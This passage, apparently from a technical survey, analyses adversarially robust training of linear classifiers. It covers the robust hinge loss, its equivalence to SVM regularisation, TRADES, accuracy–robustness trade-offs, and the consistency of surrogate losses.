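With ρ = c/n, this is the penalty of Xu and colleagues divided by n, and the result also holds for separable data because the adversary can now split an example. In the four-point example with w = (0, 2), it can move a hundredth of one point by 50, which uses the same total budget of 0.5. The score of that part falls from 2 to −98 and its loss is 99, so it adds 0.99 to the sum. Moving smaller fractions further brings the sum as close to 1 as desired. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show that distributions of this kind approach the worst case in general.

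This explains the penalty mathematically, but such distributions are implausible for images, whose pixel values are bounded. With bounded inputs, H/n + ρ||w|| is still an upper bound on the worst case, but it may overstate it. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues also object that fixing the labels assumes every recorded label is correct. Their more general model lets the adversary change labels at a finite cost.

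Variants with other transport costs also keep the norm outside the individual losses. *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) uses a Wasserstein ball of order p and raises the hinge loss to the power p. The worst-case average is then (M + ε||w||)^p, where M is the pth root of the average ordinary loss and ε is the ball's radius.

### What equivalence up to a tuning constant means

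The usual SVM penalises ||w||² rather than ||w||, and Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues note that their worst-case problem doesn't produce the squared penalty. The two penalties still select the same nonzero classifiers as their constants vary. Suppose a nonzero w minimises H + c||w||. The penalty's gradient there is cw/||w||, which equals the gradient of ||w||²/(2C) if C = ||w||/c. By convexity, the same w then also minimises ½||w||² + C H. The match can fail at w = 0, because a large enough norm penalty makes the weights exactly zero, while a squared penalty usually leaves them small but nonzero.

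This equivalence doesn't let us convert between c and C before training, because the formula involves the length of the solution. A trained classifier doesn't always determine the budget either. For example, with one feature, no offset and four examples with yᵢxᵢ equal to 1, 1, 1 and −1, the weight w = 1 minimises H + c|w| for every c from 0 to 2. The two objectives also have different values, so the minimum of the squared objective can't be interpreted as a worst-case loss.

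For linear classifiers and L2 perturbations, a similar equivalence holds for separate budgets, although the objectives differ at any given w. Let (w, b) minimise the robust sum R, let R* be the minimum, and assume that R* is positive. Dividing w and b by 1 + ε||w|| gives a classifier (w′, b′) with the same decision boundary. Substituting it into the robust sum gives

R(w, b) = H(w′, b′) / (1 − ε||w′||).

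This ratio is at least R* for every classifier whose weight vector v is shorter than 1/ε, so H + εR*||v|| ≥ R*, with equality at w′. The inequality also holds when v has length 1/ε or more, because the penalty alone is then at least R*. The rescaled classifier therefore minimises H + c||w|| with c = εR*. This constant is at most nε, because w = 0 and b = 0 give a robust sum of n.

The argument also works in reverse. If an ordinary SVM with constant C has a nonzero solution w and some remaining hinge loss H, its boundary is optimal for the robust hinge sum at the radius

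ε = ||w|| / (C H + ||w||²).

In the one-feature example with C = 2, the SVM has w = 1 and H = 2, so ε = 0.2. Robust training at this ε gives w = 1.25 and a robust sum of 2.5. The weight is larger because the robust loss requires scores of 1 + ε||w|| rather than 1, but both models make the same predictions.

### Is an ordinary SVM already robust?

Short summaries of the theorem can often be read as giving every input a separate budget ε. The abstract of Ginodi's thesis describes the ordinary SVM as equivalent to a problem in which an adversary moves points within a ball of fixed radius, although the thesis later states the shared constraint correctly. Torkamani similarly describes an adversary who manipulates features within a constraining ball.

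There is a good case for the claim. Xu and colleagues see their theorem as explaining why regularised classifiers tend to be more robust. The bound R ≤ H + nε||w|| also means that an SVM with a small training loss and a short weight vector has a small robust loss. The rescaling argument is stronger. If the minimum robust loss is positive and the optimal weights are nonzero, an ordinary SVM with a suitable C has the same boundary as the robustly trained classifier.

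That C is difficult to find. In the four-point example, again without an offset, the SVM's boundary with C = 1 is again the horizontal axis, 1 away from every point. With C = 0.1, w is (0.275, 0.4) and the distances are about 0.54, 1.11, 1.25 and 1.96. Both boundaries classify all four unperturbed points correctly, so accuracy on these points gives no reason to prefer either value of C. At a perturbation radius of 0.9, the boundary with C = 1 withstands the attack on all four points and the one with C = 0.1 on three. At 1.1, the boundary with C = 1 fails on all four, while the one with C = 0.1 still withstands the attack on three. Choosing C by accuracy on held-out data perturbed at the intended radius would account for this difference.

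The shared budget can also make a guarantee look stronger than it is. With 10,000 training examples, c = 10 lets the adversary move one example by 10 or every example by 0.001. To cover an adversary that can move every example by 0.3 at once, c would have to be 3,000.

The claim also depends on the shape of the perturbations. Xu and colleagues note that standard regularisation assumes spherical perturbations. Their counterexample is a set of photographs taken under varying background light, where each pixel can change a lot but all the pixels change by nearly the same amount. They model this with one limit on the perturbation's total length and a much smaller limit on its deviation from a uniform shift. The resulting penalty is large for weight vectors that respond to overall brightness and small for those that respond only to differences between pixels. An ordinary SVM penalises both kinds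 equally, so changing C can't reproduce this difference. The modified training problem is still a second-order cone programme.

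## Natural error, robust error and what the loss bounds

We minimise the robust hinge loss to reduce a classifier's mistakes, which can occur with or without an adversary. Let (x, y) be a random example from the distribution that the classifier will face. We count a score of exactly zero as a mistake.

### Three errors and how they add up

The three errors are the probabilities

natural error = P[y f(x) ≤ 0],

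robust error = P[y f(x + δ) ≤ 0 for some ||δ|| ≤ ε],

boundary error = P[y f(x) > 0, but y f(x + δ) ≤ 0 for some ||δ|| ≤ ε].

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, base a training method on the identity

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

To prove it, split the inputs that count towards the robust error by whether the classifier gets the unperturbed input right. Every natural mistake is also a robust mistake, because the budget allows δ = 0, which leaves the input unchanged. The remaining inputs are those that the classifier gets right until the adversary perturbs them, and their probability is the boundary error. No input is in both groups, so the probabilities add.

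For a linear classifier with nonzero weights, an input with distance margin m counts towards the natural error if m ≤ 0, the boundary error if 0 < m ≤ ε, and the robust error if m ≤ ε.

Some authors measure how often a perturbation changes the prediction, whatever the true label. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) call this probability the susceptibility in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, and note that the robust error is at most the natural error plus the susceptibility. The robust error can be smaller than this sum because a perturbation may also turn a wrong prediction into a right one, as Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019) discuss in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*. Suppose a linear classifier gets 93 of 100 inputs right, and 10 of those 93 and 3 of the other 7 lie within ε of its boundary. Its natural error is 7%, its boundary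 error 10% and its robust error 17%. Its susceptibility is 13%, so the upper bound on its robust error is 20%.

### From the errors to the loss

The expected robust hinge loss completes a chain of bounds:

natural error ≤ robust error ≤ E[max over ||δ|| ≤ ε of [1 − y f(x + δ)]₊].

The first inequality follows from the identity, since the boundary error is never negative. The second holds because the worst-case loss is never negative and is at least 1 on every robust mistake. The ordinary hinge loss bounds the error count for the same reason. The argument does not use linearity, so it also covers neural networks.

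For linear classifiers, Khim and Loh relate the robust error to the average loss on n training examples. If every input has length at most R and we consider only weight vectors of length at most M, with no offset, then with probability at least 1 − η

robust error ≤ average robust hinge loss + (2R + ε)M/√n + 3√(ln(2/η)/(2n)).

With R = 1, M = 10, ε = 0.1, n = 10,000 and η = 0.05, the extra terms add about 0.25 to the bound. The adversary accounts for only 0.01 of this, through the term εM/√n. It affects the bound mainly through the training loss.

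### How loose the bound can be

Let s be an example's worst score. The gap between the expected loss and the robust error is exactly

E[(1 − s) · 1{0 < s < 1}] + E[|s| · 1{s ≤ 0}],

where 1{ } is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The first term comes from examples that no permitted perturbation can flip but whose worst score is below 1. If every example has a worst score of 0.1, the robust error is zero and the expected loss is 0.9. Scaling the classifier by ten removes this part of the gap, but it also multiplies the second term by ten, because that term is proportional to the size of the wrong scores. If any example has a negative worst score, no scale removes both parts of the gap.

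The second term also means that one bad mistake can outweigh many small ones. Suppose two classifiers are tested on the same 100 examples. The first has a worst score of −59 on one example and at least 1 on the rest, so its robust error is 1% and its average robust hinge loss is 0.6. The second has a worst score of −0.5 on 30 examples and at least 1 on the rest, so its robust error is 30% but its average loss is 0.45. Choosing the classifier with the lower loss would therefore select the second, which makes 30 times as many mistakes.

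The bound is most useful when the loss is small. An expected loss of 0.05 guarantees a robust error of at most 5%. The bound is uninformative when the expected loss is above 1, because an error rate can never exceed 1.

### An accurate feature and a robust feature

A distribution with two features shows how the ordinary and robust losses can lead to different classifiers. The labels y = ±1 are equally likely, and the perturbation budget is ε = 0.5. Feature 1 is always 0.1y, so it is perfectly reliable but small. Feature 2 is 2y with probability 0.9 and −2y otherwise, so it is large but sometimes wrong.

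A linear classifier through the origin, with weights (w₁, w₂), has signed score 0.1w₁ + 2w₂ on nine tenths of the examples and 0.1w₁ − 2w₂ on the rest. Its natural error is zero only if both scores are positive, which requires 0.1w₁ > 2|w₂|. The larger score is then less than 0.2w₁, so every example lies less than 0.2 from the boundary. The adversary can move each example by 0.5, which is enough to make the classifier misclassify all of them, so the robust error is 1.

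A classifier that uses only feature 2, with a positive weight, is wrong on a tenth of the examples. Every example is at distance 2 from its boundary, so the adversary can't cause any more mistakes, and the natural and robust errors are both 0.1.

| Weights | Natural error | Robust error | Ordinary hinge loss | Robust hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| (0, 2/3) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.233 | 0.267 |
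| (0.135, 0.662) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.231 | 0.265 |

For w = (10, 0), every ordinary score is 1, and the perturbation lowers it by 0.5 × 10 = 5, to −4, so the robust loss is 5. For w = (0, 2/3), the ordinary scores are 4/3 and −4/3, and the perturbation lowers each by 1/3. Nine tenths of the examples then score 1 and have no loss. The rest score −5/3 and have a loss of 8/3, so the average robust loss is 0.267.

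The ordinary hinge loss is lowest for the classifier with no natural errors, even though all of its predictions are vulnerable. The robust loss is lower for the classifier with a 10% natural error, because the other 90% of its predictions are safe. The third row, the exact minimiser of the robust loss, gives feature 1 a little weight, which slightly reduces the loss and changes neither error.

By the rescaling argument from the previous section, a soft-margin SVM that uses the average hinge loss rather than the total has the same boundary as the robust minimiser when C is about 3.8. When C is large enough, the SVM returns (10, 0).

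A more flexible classifier would face the same conflict. The input (0.1, 2) always has label +1 and the input (−0.1, 2) always has label −1, and they are only 0.2 apart. If any classifier labels both correctly, the adversary can flip either prediction by moving that input onto the other. The same is true of (0.1, −2) and (−0.1, −2), so zero natural error implies a robust error of 1 on this distribution.

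### TRADES

The robust hinge loss applies a single loss to the perturbed input, so it offers no direct way to weigh natural errors against boundary errors. Zhang and colleagues also argue that such a worst-case loss may not be a tight bound on the robust error in complex problems. Their method, TRADES, uses one term for each part of the decomposition. With the hinge loss, its objective is to minimise

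E[ [1 − y f(x)]₊ + max over ||δ|| ≤ ε of [1 − f(x) f(x + δ)/λ]₊ ].

The first term is the ordinary hinge loss on the clean input, which bounds the natural error. The second term compares the clean and perturbed scores. If some perturbation changes the sign of the score, the product f(x) f(x + δ) is negative and the penalty exceeds 1, so this term bounds the boundary error. The second term does not involve the label, so training can also use unlabelled inputs.

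The constant λ > 0 sets the balance between the natural loss and the robustness penalty. In the two-feature example with λ = 1, the TRADES objective is 5 for w = (10, 0) and 0.233 for w = (0, 2/3). With λ = 100, the penalty depends much less on the scores, and the values become 1.04 and 1.22. The classifier with zero natural error, w = (10, 0), now has the lower objective.

For a linear classifier, this flexibility makes the penalty non-convex in the weights. With weights (0, v) in the same example, the penalty is [1 − 3v²/λ]₊, which peaks at v = 0.

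*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) repeats an earlier criticism that TRADES pulls the clean and perturbed outputs together even when the clean prediction is wrong. The TRADES penalty bounds the susceptibility, which includes predictions that change from wrong to right. MART, a method developed after TRADES, treats misclassified examples separately.

Zhang and colleagues tested their bound with the hinge loss on a network that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 3s, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. The measured robust error was 0.6 to 0.7%, and the bound exceeded it by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, so the bound was about twice the error.

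On CIFAR10, with cross-entropy and a perturbation limit of 0.031 per pixel, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 50.6% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. On handwritten digits, with a limit of 0.1 per pixel, the same change increased accuracy under attack from 91.1% to 95.7% and reduced clean accuracy much less, from 99.4% to 99.2%.

### Distributions that force a trade-off

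*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known construction. One feature equals the label y with probability p, and d further features each have mean ηy and standard deviation 1. Each of these d features is only weakly predictive, but their average predicts the label almost perfectly. An adversary that can change each feature by 2η can give the weak features the same distribution as those of the other class. Any classifier with natural error α then has robust accuracy at most αp/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs is at most 19% accurate under attack.

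Tsipras and colleagues also analyse a soft-margin SVM with a weight vector of length 1 on this distribution, for η at least 4/√d and p at most 0.975. Minimising the ordinary hinge loss gives over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% accuracy under attack. Minimising the worst-case hinge loss gives accuracy p both on clean data and under attack.

Their adversary has a separate limit for each feature, and the result does not hold for an L2 ball. With η = 4/√d, shifting all d weak features by 2η takes a perturbation of L2 length 8. An adversary with an L2 limit below 1 can lower the mean of the combined weak score from 4 to no less than 3. The score's standard deviation is 1, so the averaging classifier remains over 99% accurate under attack. Under an L2 limit, a trade-off is unavoidable only if the reliable features are small in Euclidean terms, as in the two-feature example.

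Gaussian classes allow an exact calculation for linear classifiers and L2 perturbations. Suppose that x has mean yμ and covariance Σ, and that the labels are equally likely. For a classifier through the origin, with Φ the standard normal distribution function,

natural error = Φ(−w·μ / √(w·Σw)),

robust error = Φ(−(w·μ − ε||w||) / √(w·Σw)).

The natural error is lowest when w points along Σ⁻¹μ. If ε is less than ||μ||, the robust error is lowest when w points along (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ for some τ that grows with ε. Adding τI shifts weight away from features that have little noise but a small mean. The two directions are the same only if μ is an eigenvector of Σ, for example when the noise is equal in every direction.

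For example, let μ = (0.5, 2) and let the two independent features have standard deviations of 0.25 and 2. At ε = 0.5, the classifier that minimises natural error has a natural error of 1.3% and a robust error of 32.9%. The classifier that minimises robust error has a natural error of 7.4% and a robust error of 18.1%. More data would not remove the difference between the two classifiers, because the calculation already uses the true distribution.

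*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models that infer a classifier from examples in their input. Even with unlimited data, adversarial training at any positive perturbation budget lowers clean accuracy by a constant amount, except in one special case where accuracy does not fall.

Other exact results describe training when the number of features is large. In *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, Sabelli (2026) derives differential equations that predict how the L2 worst-case loss falls as models such as logistic regression are trained on two Gaussian classes. Random variation between runs disappears as the number of features grows.

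### Measured costs and scarce data

Tsipras and colleagues also trained neural networks against L2 perturbations. Their results on CIFAR10 were:

| L2 budget | Ordinary training: clean accuracy | Ordinary training: under attack | Adversarial training: clean accuracy | Adversarial training: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 92.2% | 45.6% | 91.8% | 84.7% |
| 0.31 | 92.2% | 8.8% | 88.4% | 68.7% |
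| 1.25 | 92.2% | 3.3% | 75.8% | 39.8% |

At the smallest perturbation budget, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 39 percentage points and lowered clean accuracy by less than half a point. At the largest budget, it raised accuracy under attack by 36 points and lowered clean accuracy by 16. The attacks were approximate, so true robust accuracy may be lower than measured. With few training examples, adversarial training improved clean accuracy on handwritten digits, probably because it discouraged the network from fitting accidental details. This benefit disappeared as the training set grew.

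Adversarial training can also increase robust error when data are scarce. Clarysse and colleagues prove this for a linear problem in which the first of d features is yr/2, the others are noise, and the adversary can change only the first. When there are fewer than d − 1 examples, the robust error of the maximum-margin classifier rises steadily with the perturbation budget used in training.

One experiment uses d = 1,000, r = 12 and 50 examples, with noise of standard deviation 1 and a perturbation budget of 4.5 in both training and testing. The paper's formula puts the robust error between 0.2% and 6% after ordinary training and between 23% and 35% after adversarial training, each with 95% probability. With so few examples, the noise features separate them by chance. Adversarial training shrinks the useful feature from 6 to 1.5 but leaves the noise features at full size, so the classifier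 relies more on noise.

The result depends on an attack aimed at the useful feature. Clarysse and colleagues extend it to attacks that limit the sum of the absolute changes, but it does not hold for an L2 ball, where hard-margin robust training leaves the boundary unchanged.

The same effect appeared in neural networks. On photographs of birds that the adversary could darken or brighten, adversarial training raised the robust error when there were fewer than about 200 training images and lowered it when there were more. With 20 images, it reduced susceptibility slightly but increased natural error by more.

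### Well-separated classes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that the trade-off is not inherent in standard image tasks. Suppose that inputs from different classes are always at least 2r apart, and let D₊(x) and D₋(x) be the distances from x to the nearest possible positive and negative inputs. They use the score

f(x) = (D₋(x) − D₊(x)) / (2r).

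For a positive input, D₊ is zero and D₋ is at least 2r, so the score is at least 1. Moving the input by ε changes each distance by at most ε, so the score changes by at most ε/r and stays positive if ε is less than r. The same argument with signs reversed covers negative inputs, so the natural and robust errors are both zero. Dividing f by 1 − ε/r also raises every worst score to at least 1, which makes the robust hinge loss zero.

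In the two-feature example, the classes are 0.2 apart, so r = 0.1. The trade-off at ε = 0.5 disappears for any ε below 0.1, because w = (10, 0) is then both accurate and robust.

For each pair of images from different classes, Yang and colleagues measured the largest single-pixel difference. The smallest value among CIFAR10 training images was 0.212, compared with a usual budget of 0.031. On handwritten digits it was 0.737, compared with 0.1. On a data set of house numbers, it was 0.094 after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images. An L2 distance is never smaller than the largest single-pixel difference, so the CIFAR10 figure guarantees enough separation for L2 budgets below 0.106. The L2 separation is probably much larger, but these measurements don't show that it is large enough for the budgets of 0.31 and 1.25 in the table above.

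Such a classifier exists, but its formula doesn't provide a way to find it, because it uses the distance to every possible input of each class. Yang and colleagues found that the methods that produced the most robust networks had large gaps between training and test accuracy. They attribute the observed trade-off to training methods that either let scores change too quickly near the data or generalise poorly. Adding dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, narrowed the gaps for some methods.

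Classes that overlap need a different argument. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) allows classifiers of any shape and compares the one with the lowest robust error to the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest natural error. Under regularity conditions on the distribution, their decision regions differ within any bounded part of the space by a distance of at most order √ε, or order ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth. Near a smooth boundary the two labels are almost equally likely, so a shift of order ε raises the natural error only by order ε².

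Morris and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Nakkiran, who constructed a problem in which no linear classifier achieves low values of both errors, and attributed this to the classifiers being too simple. But flexible classifiers need far more data. The finite-sample version of the new result requires on the order of ε^(−Cd) examples, where d is the number of features and C is between 1.5 and 3. For ten features and ε = 0.1, that is between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ examples, ignoring constants.

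## Whether minimising the robust hinge loss minimises robust error

If a class of classifiers can bring the robust hinge loss arbitrarily close to zero, minimising the loss also minimises the robust error, because the loss is an upper bound on the error. Otherwise, on some distributions, the loss can approach its minimum while the robust error stays far above the lowest achievable value. Replacing the hinge loss with another convex loss does not solve this problem. Some non-convex losses do, but they are much harder to minimise.

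### The difficulty of minimising robust error directly

For a linear classifier, the robust error on the training set is the share of examples with a distance margin of at most ε. Like the number of ordinary mistakes, it is constant almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero there and can't guide optimisation. If some hyperplane keeps every example more than ε away on the correct side, the hard-margin SVM finds one by convex optimisation. The problem is hard when no such hyperplane exists, because minimising the error then requires choosing which examples will violate the margin.

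With ε = 0, minimising robust error on the training set is the NP-hard problem of finding the hyperplane with the fewest training errors. A positive ε does not make the problem easier if inputs can have any length, because multiplying every input by a large enough factor makes a fixed ε negligible. The more informative results therefore assume that inputs have length at most 1. In *Efficient Learning of Linear Perceptrons*, Ben-David and Simon (2000) look for a hyperplane whose natural error on the training set is no higher than the lowest robust error of any hyperplane. They give a polynomial-time algorithm for each fixed ε > 0. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no algorithm finds such a hyperplane for every ε in time polynomial in the sample size and 1/ε.

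Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2019), in *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin*, show how fast the running time grows as ε shrinks. Let OPT be the lowest robust error of any hyperplane on the true distribution. Their algorithm finds a hyperplane with natural error at most 1.01 OPT + τ, for any chosen accuracy τ > 0. Its running time is polynomial in d/τ, multiplied by 2 to a power of about 1/ε² (100 when ε = 0.1), ignoring logarithmic factors. Even if a larger constant replaces 1.01, the exponent must still grow almost as fast as 1/ε² under the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard logical satisfiability problems are. Minimising the robust error is at least as hard, because a hyperplane with robust error OPT has natural error at most OPT.

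Exact solvers often fail to find a proven optimum even with small training sets. *Rank-one convexification for quadratic optimization problems with step function penalties* reviews tests by Brooks on 1,425 instances of the SVM problem with an error count in place of the hinge loss. The solver finished 39% of them. On the rest, the average gap between its best solution and its lower bound was over 70% after ten minutes. In newer tests, a commercial solver did not find a proven optimum for any instance with 200 examples.

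These solvers give each example a variable zᵢ, equal to 0 or 1, and require its signed score to be at least 1 − Mzᵢ for some large constant M. To obtain lower bounds, they allow fractional values of zᵢ. Setting w = 0 and every zᵢ = 1/M then satisfies all the constraints with an objective close to zero, so the lower bound is also close to zero. For any given classifier, the smallest fractional zᵢ allowed is the example's hinge loss divided by M, or its robust hinge loss divided by M if the constraints use worst scores. Minimising the robust hinge loss is therefore a relaxation of minimising the robust error, and the relaxation can be loose.

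### Calibration and consistency

A classifier's surrogate risk is its expected surrogate loss, and its excess surrogate risk is that value minus the lowest surrogate risk in the class of classifiers being considered. A surrogate loss is consistent for a distribution if, whenever the excess surrogate risk of a sequence of classifiers tends to zero, their excess error also tends to zero. If this holds for every distribution, the loss is called consistent without naming a distribution.

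Calibration is the same requirement for distributions concentrated on a single input, where the label is +1 with some probability η. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues note in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) that consistency always implies calibration. Without an adversary, calibration also implies consistency for continuous losses of the signed score if the learner may use any measurable function, which includes practically every function one could write down. The learner can then choose the score at each input separately.

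This freedom makes the ordinary hinge loss consistent. At an input where the label is +1 with probability η, a score s between −1 and 1 has expected hinge loss

η(1 − s) + (1 − η)(1 + s) = 1 − (2η − 1)s.

If η > 1/2, the best score is 1, with expected loss 2(1 − η). Any score with the wrong sign has expected loss at least 1, so its excess is at least 2η − 1. The wrong prediction raises the probability of a mistake from 1 − η to η, which is also an increase of 2η − 1. So the excess error is at most the excess hinge risk at every input, and therefore also on average over inputs. The case η < 1/2 is symmetric, and at η = 1/2 both predictions are equally good.

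The argument at η = 1/2 requires a score of zero to count as a prediction. In the previous section, it counted as a mistake for both labels, but from here on it counts as a prediction of +1. Meunier and colleagues argue that consistency results need such a convention. Otherwise, a score of zero at η = 1/2 would have the lowest possible hinge risk and an error of 1, and no convex loss would be consistent even without an adversary.

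### A counterexample with one input

Suppose every example has the same input x₀ and its label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Every classifier has a robust error of at least 1/2, because its prediction at x₀ is wrong half the time. Every classifier also has a robust hinge risk of at least 1, because for any score, the average of the ordinary hinge losses on the two labels is at least 1.

The constant score 1/2 attains both minimum values. Its hinge loss is 1/2 for label +1 and 3/2 for label −1, which gives a risk of 1. No perturbation changes its prediction, so its robust error is 1/2.

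Now take a score that equals 1/n at x₀ and −1/n everywhere else. The adversary can make the signed score −1/n for either label, by moving the input slightly if the label is +1 and leaving it at x₀ if the label is −1. The loss is then always 1 + 1/n, so the risk approaches its minimum of 1 as n grows. But the robust error is 1 for every n, because the input is always misclassified.

In this example, the exact minimisers of the robust hinge risk also minimise robust error. When the scores in the ball lie between −1 and 1, the excess risk is half the difference between the highest and lowest scores. A minimiser must therefore be constant over the ball, and its robust error is 1/2. The failure occurs only for classifiers whose risk is close to the minimum but above it, and a training algorithm usually stops at such a classifier.

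Linear classifiers fail in the same way. The score w·(x − x₀) is zero at x₀ and ranges from −ε||w|| to ε||w|| over the ball. The classifier's robust hinge risk is 1 + ε||w||, which tends to 1 as w shrinks. For any nonzero w, the boundary passes through x₀ and the robust error is 1. If x₀ is the origin and training starts with b = 0, subgradient descent shrinks w towards zero and leaves b at zero, because the two labels' subgradients for b cancel.

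The example also works when the probability is spread over many points. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, give both classes the same uniform distribution on a ball of radius R and set the perturbation budget to 2R, so the adversary can move any input onto any other.

### Which losses are consistent for every distribution

Meunier and colleagues prove that no convex loss φ of the signed score is calibrated against an adversary, so none is consistent. When the labels are balanced, a constant score a has risk ½φ(a) + ½φ(−a), which is at least φ(0) because φ is convex. A score of zero therefore always minimises this risk. Scores just above and just below zero are almost as good, and the adversary can switch between them.

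Frank and Niles-Weed show that this is the only obstacle when the learner may use any measurable function. Suppose that φ is continuous, never negative, never increasing and tends to zero for large scores. The loss is then consistent for every distribution if and only if some score a satisfies

½φ(a) + ½φ(−a) < φ(0).

In other words, with balanced labels, committing to a prediction must have a lower risk than a score of zero.

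The proof lets the adversary move first, replacing each class's distribution with another while moving no point by more than ε. With unrestricted classifiers, this order gives the same value as the original game. Any sequence that minimises the robust surrogate risk must therefore also minimise the ordinary surrogate risk on the optimally attacked data. If the condition holds, the expected loss of a score near zero exceeds that of the best score by at least a fixed amount, whatever the label probabilities are, so scores near zero must become rare on the attacked data. This rules out the sequence in the counterexample, whose scores change sign with almost no change in the loss.

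The ramp loss with ceiling c, min(c, [1 − y f(x)]₊), satisfies the condition when c is below 2 and fails it when c is 2 or above. For c between 1 and 2, for example, a constant score of 1 has risk c/2 on balanced labels, while a score of zero has risk 1. In the one-input example with c = 1, the constant score 1 has a robust risk of 1/2 and the scores ±1/n have a robust risk of 1, so minimising the ramp loss selects the constant score.

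A non-convex loss is not necessarily calibrated. The sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^a) is bounded and therefore non-convex, but its values at a and −a add up to 1, so every score is equally good on balanced labels. Meunier and colleagues shift the loss to the right by some τ > 0, giving 1/(1 + e^(a − τ)), which makes a score of zero worse than a large positive or negative score. They proved that such shifted losses are calibrated but left open whether they are consistent, and the theorem of Frank and Niles-Weed resolved that question.

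For the ramp loss with c = 1, the excess robust error is at most the excess robust ramp risk. The robust ramp risk is never below the robust error, and both have the same minimum over all measurable functions, so subtracting that minimum from each gives the inequality.

### The cost of a ramp loss

For a linear classifier with an offset and no limit on ||w||, minimising the robust ramp loss with c = 1 is as hard as minimising the robust error. Multiplying w and b by a growing constant sends the ramp loss to zero for every example with a distance margin above ε and leaves it at 1 for every example with a margin below ε. The lowest average ramp loss therefore equals the lowest robust error, apart from ties at the boundary, which a small shift of b removes. On n examples the error is a multiple of 1/n, so a classifier whose average ramp loss is less than 1/n above the minimum also has the fewest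 robust errors.

The flat part of the ramp also makes local training less effective. An example whose worst score is below zero has a loss of 1 and a gradient of zero, so it doesn't influence the next step. If all the examples start in this region, a gradient method cannot move. The hinge loss has a nonzero slope there, which helps to correct mistakes. *Rank-one convexification for quadratic optimization problems with step function penalties* notes that users of non-convex SVM losses usually rely on heuristics or local methods that may miss the global minimum.

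### When the hinge loss is still consistent

A convex loss can be consistent for a particular distribution even if it is not consistent for all distributions. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) builds on the criterion that, for distributions with a density, losses such as the hinge are consistent exactly when the classifier with the lowest robust error is unique, in the sense that any classifier that agrees with two optimal classifiers wherever they agree is also optimal. Equivalently, some optimal attack leaves zero probability on the inputs where both labels are equally likely.

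Two Gaussian classes on a line show where consistency fails. Suppose the classes are equally likely, with means −1 and 1 and standard deviation 1. For ε below 1, the adversary's best attack moves each class towards the other by ε. The attacked classes still have different means, so their labels are equally likely at only one point, and the hinge loss is consistent. For ε of 1 or more, the adversary can make the classes identical, and the hinge loss is no longer consistent. The budget ε = 1 is also where w = 0 becomes a minimiser of the average robust hinge loss for a linear classifier, because half the difference between the class means is 1.

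At ε = 1.5, a constant prediction has a robust error of 50%, which is the best possible. The score wx with a small positive w has a robust error of 69%, even though its robust hinge risk is about 1 + 0.5w, close to the minimum of 1. In this example, a nearly minimal robust hinge risk therefore does not guarantee a nearly minimal robust error.

Frank also bounds how quickly the robust error falls. Suppose that, under an optimal attack, the probability of label +1 differs from 1/2 by at least α at almost every input. For the hinge loss, the general bound becomes

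excess robust error ≤ 2.62/(2α) × excess robust hinge risk,

where 2.62 approximates (3 + √5)/2. At α = 1/4 the factor is about 5.2, and it grows without limit as α approaches zero. The factor is 1 when the lowest possible robust error is zero.

Label noise alone therefore does not make the hinge loss inconsistent. In one of Frank's examples, inputs are uniform on two intervals separated by a gap of 2δ, and a quarter of the labels in each interval are wrong. For ε up to δ, the adversary cannot make the labels more ambiguous than they already are, so the bound holds with α = 1/4. However, the condition must hold for the attacked data, and this is not guaranteed when it holds for the original data. It is an open question which properties of the original data would be sufficient.

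In the Gaussian case, label probabilities come arbitrarily close to 1/2 near the midpoint, so no positive α works. Frank gives a weaker bound that depends on how much attacked probability lies near that point. When the means are at most √2 standard deviations apart and ε is less than half that distance, the bound on the excess robust error shrinks like the square root of the excess hinge risk, up to a logarithmic factor. Frank leaves open whether these rates are the best possible.

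### Linear classifiers and small networks

An SVM can choose only a hyperplane, so theorems about all measurable functions do not settle whether minimising the robust hinge loss minimises its robust error. In *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020), Bao, Scott and Sugiyama studied linear classifiers through the origin with ||w|| = 1. They found that convex losses are not calibrated for this class. They proposed a family of bounded losses that are calibrated, and concluded that these losses are also consistent.

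Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, prove this conclusion wrong. Without assumptions about the distribution, no continuous loss of the signed score is consistent for that class, and neither is the robust version of any such non-increasing loss. For their counterexample, they label points on a disk using a fixed line, then flip some of the labels, more often in some regions than in others. The line still minimises the robust error, but the flips move the minimiser of the surrogate away from it.

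The original study also used a non-standard definition of calibration, which compares a classifier's risk at one input with the lowest risk at any input. *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (Awasthi, Mao and colleagues, 2021) uses the standard definition and confirms that convex losses are not calibrated for unit-length linear classifiers, whether or not the loss includes a worst-case perturbation.

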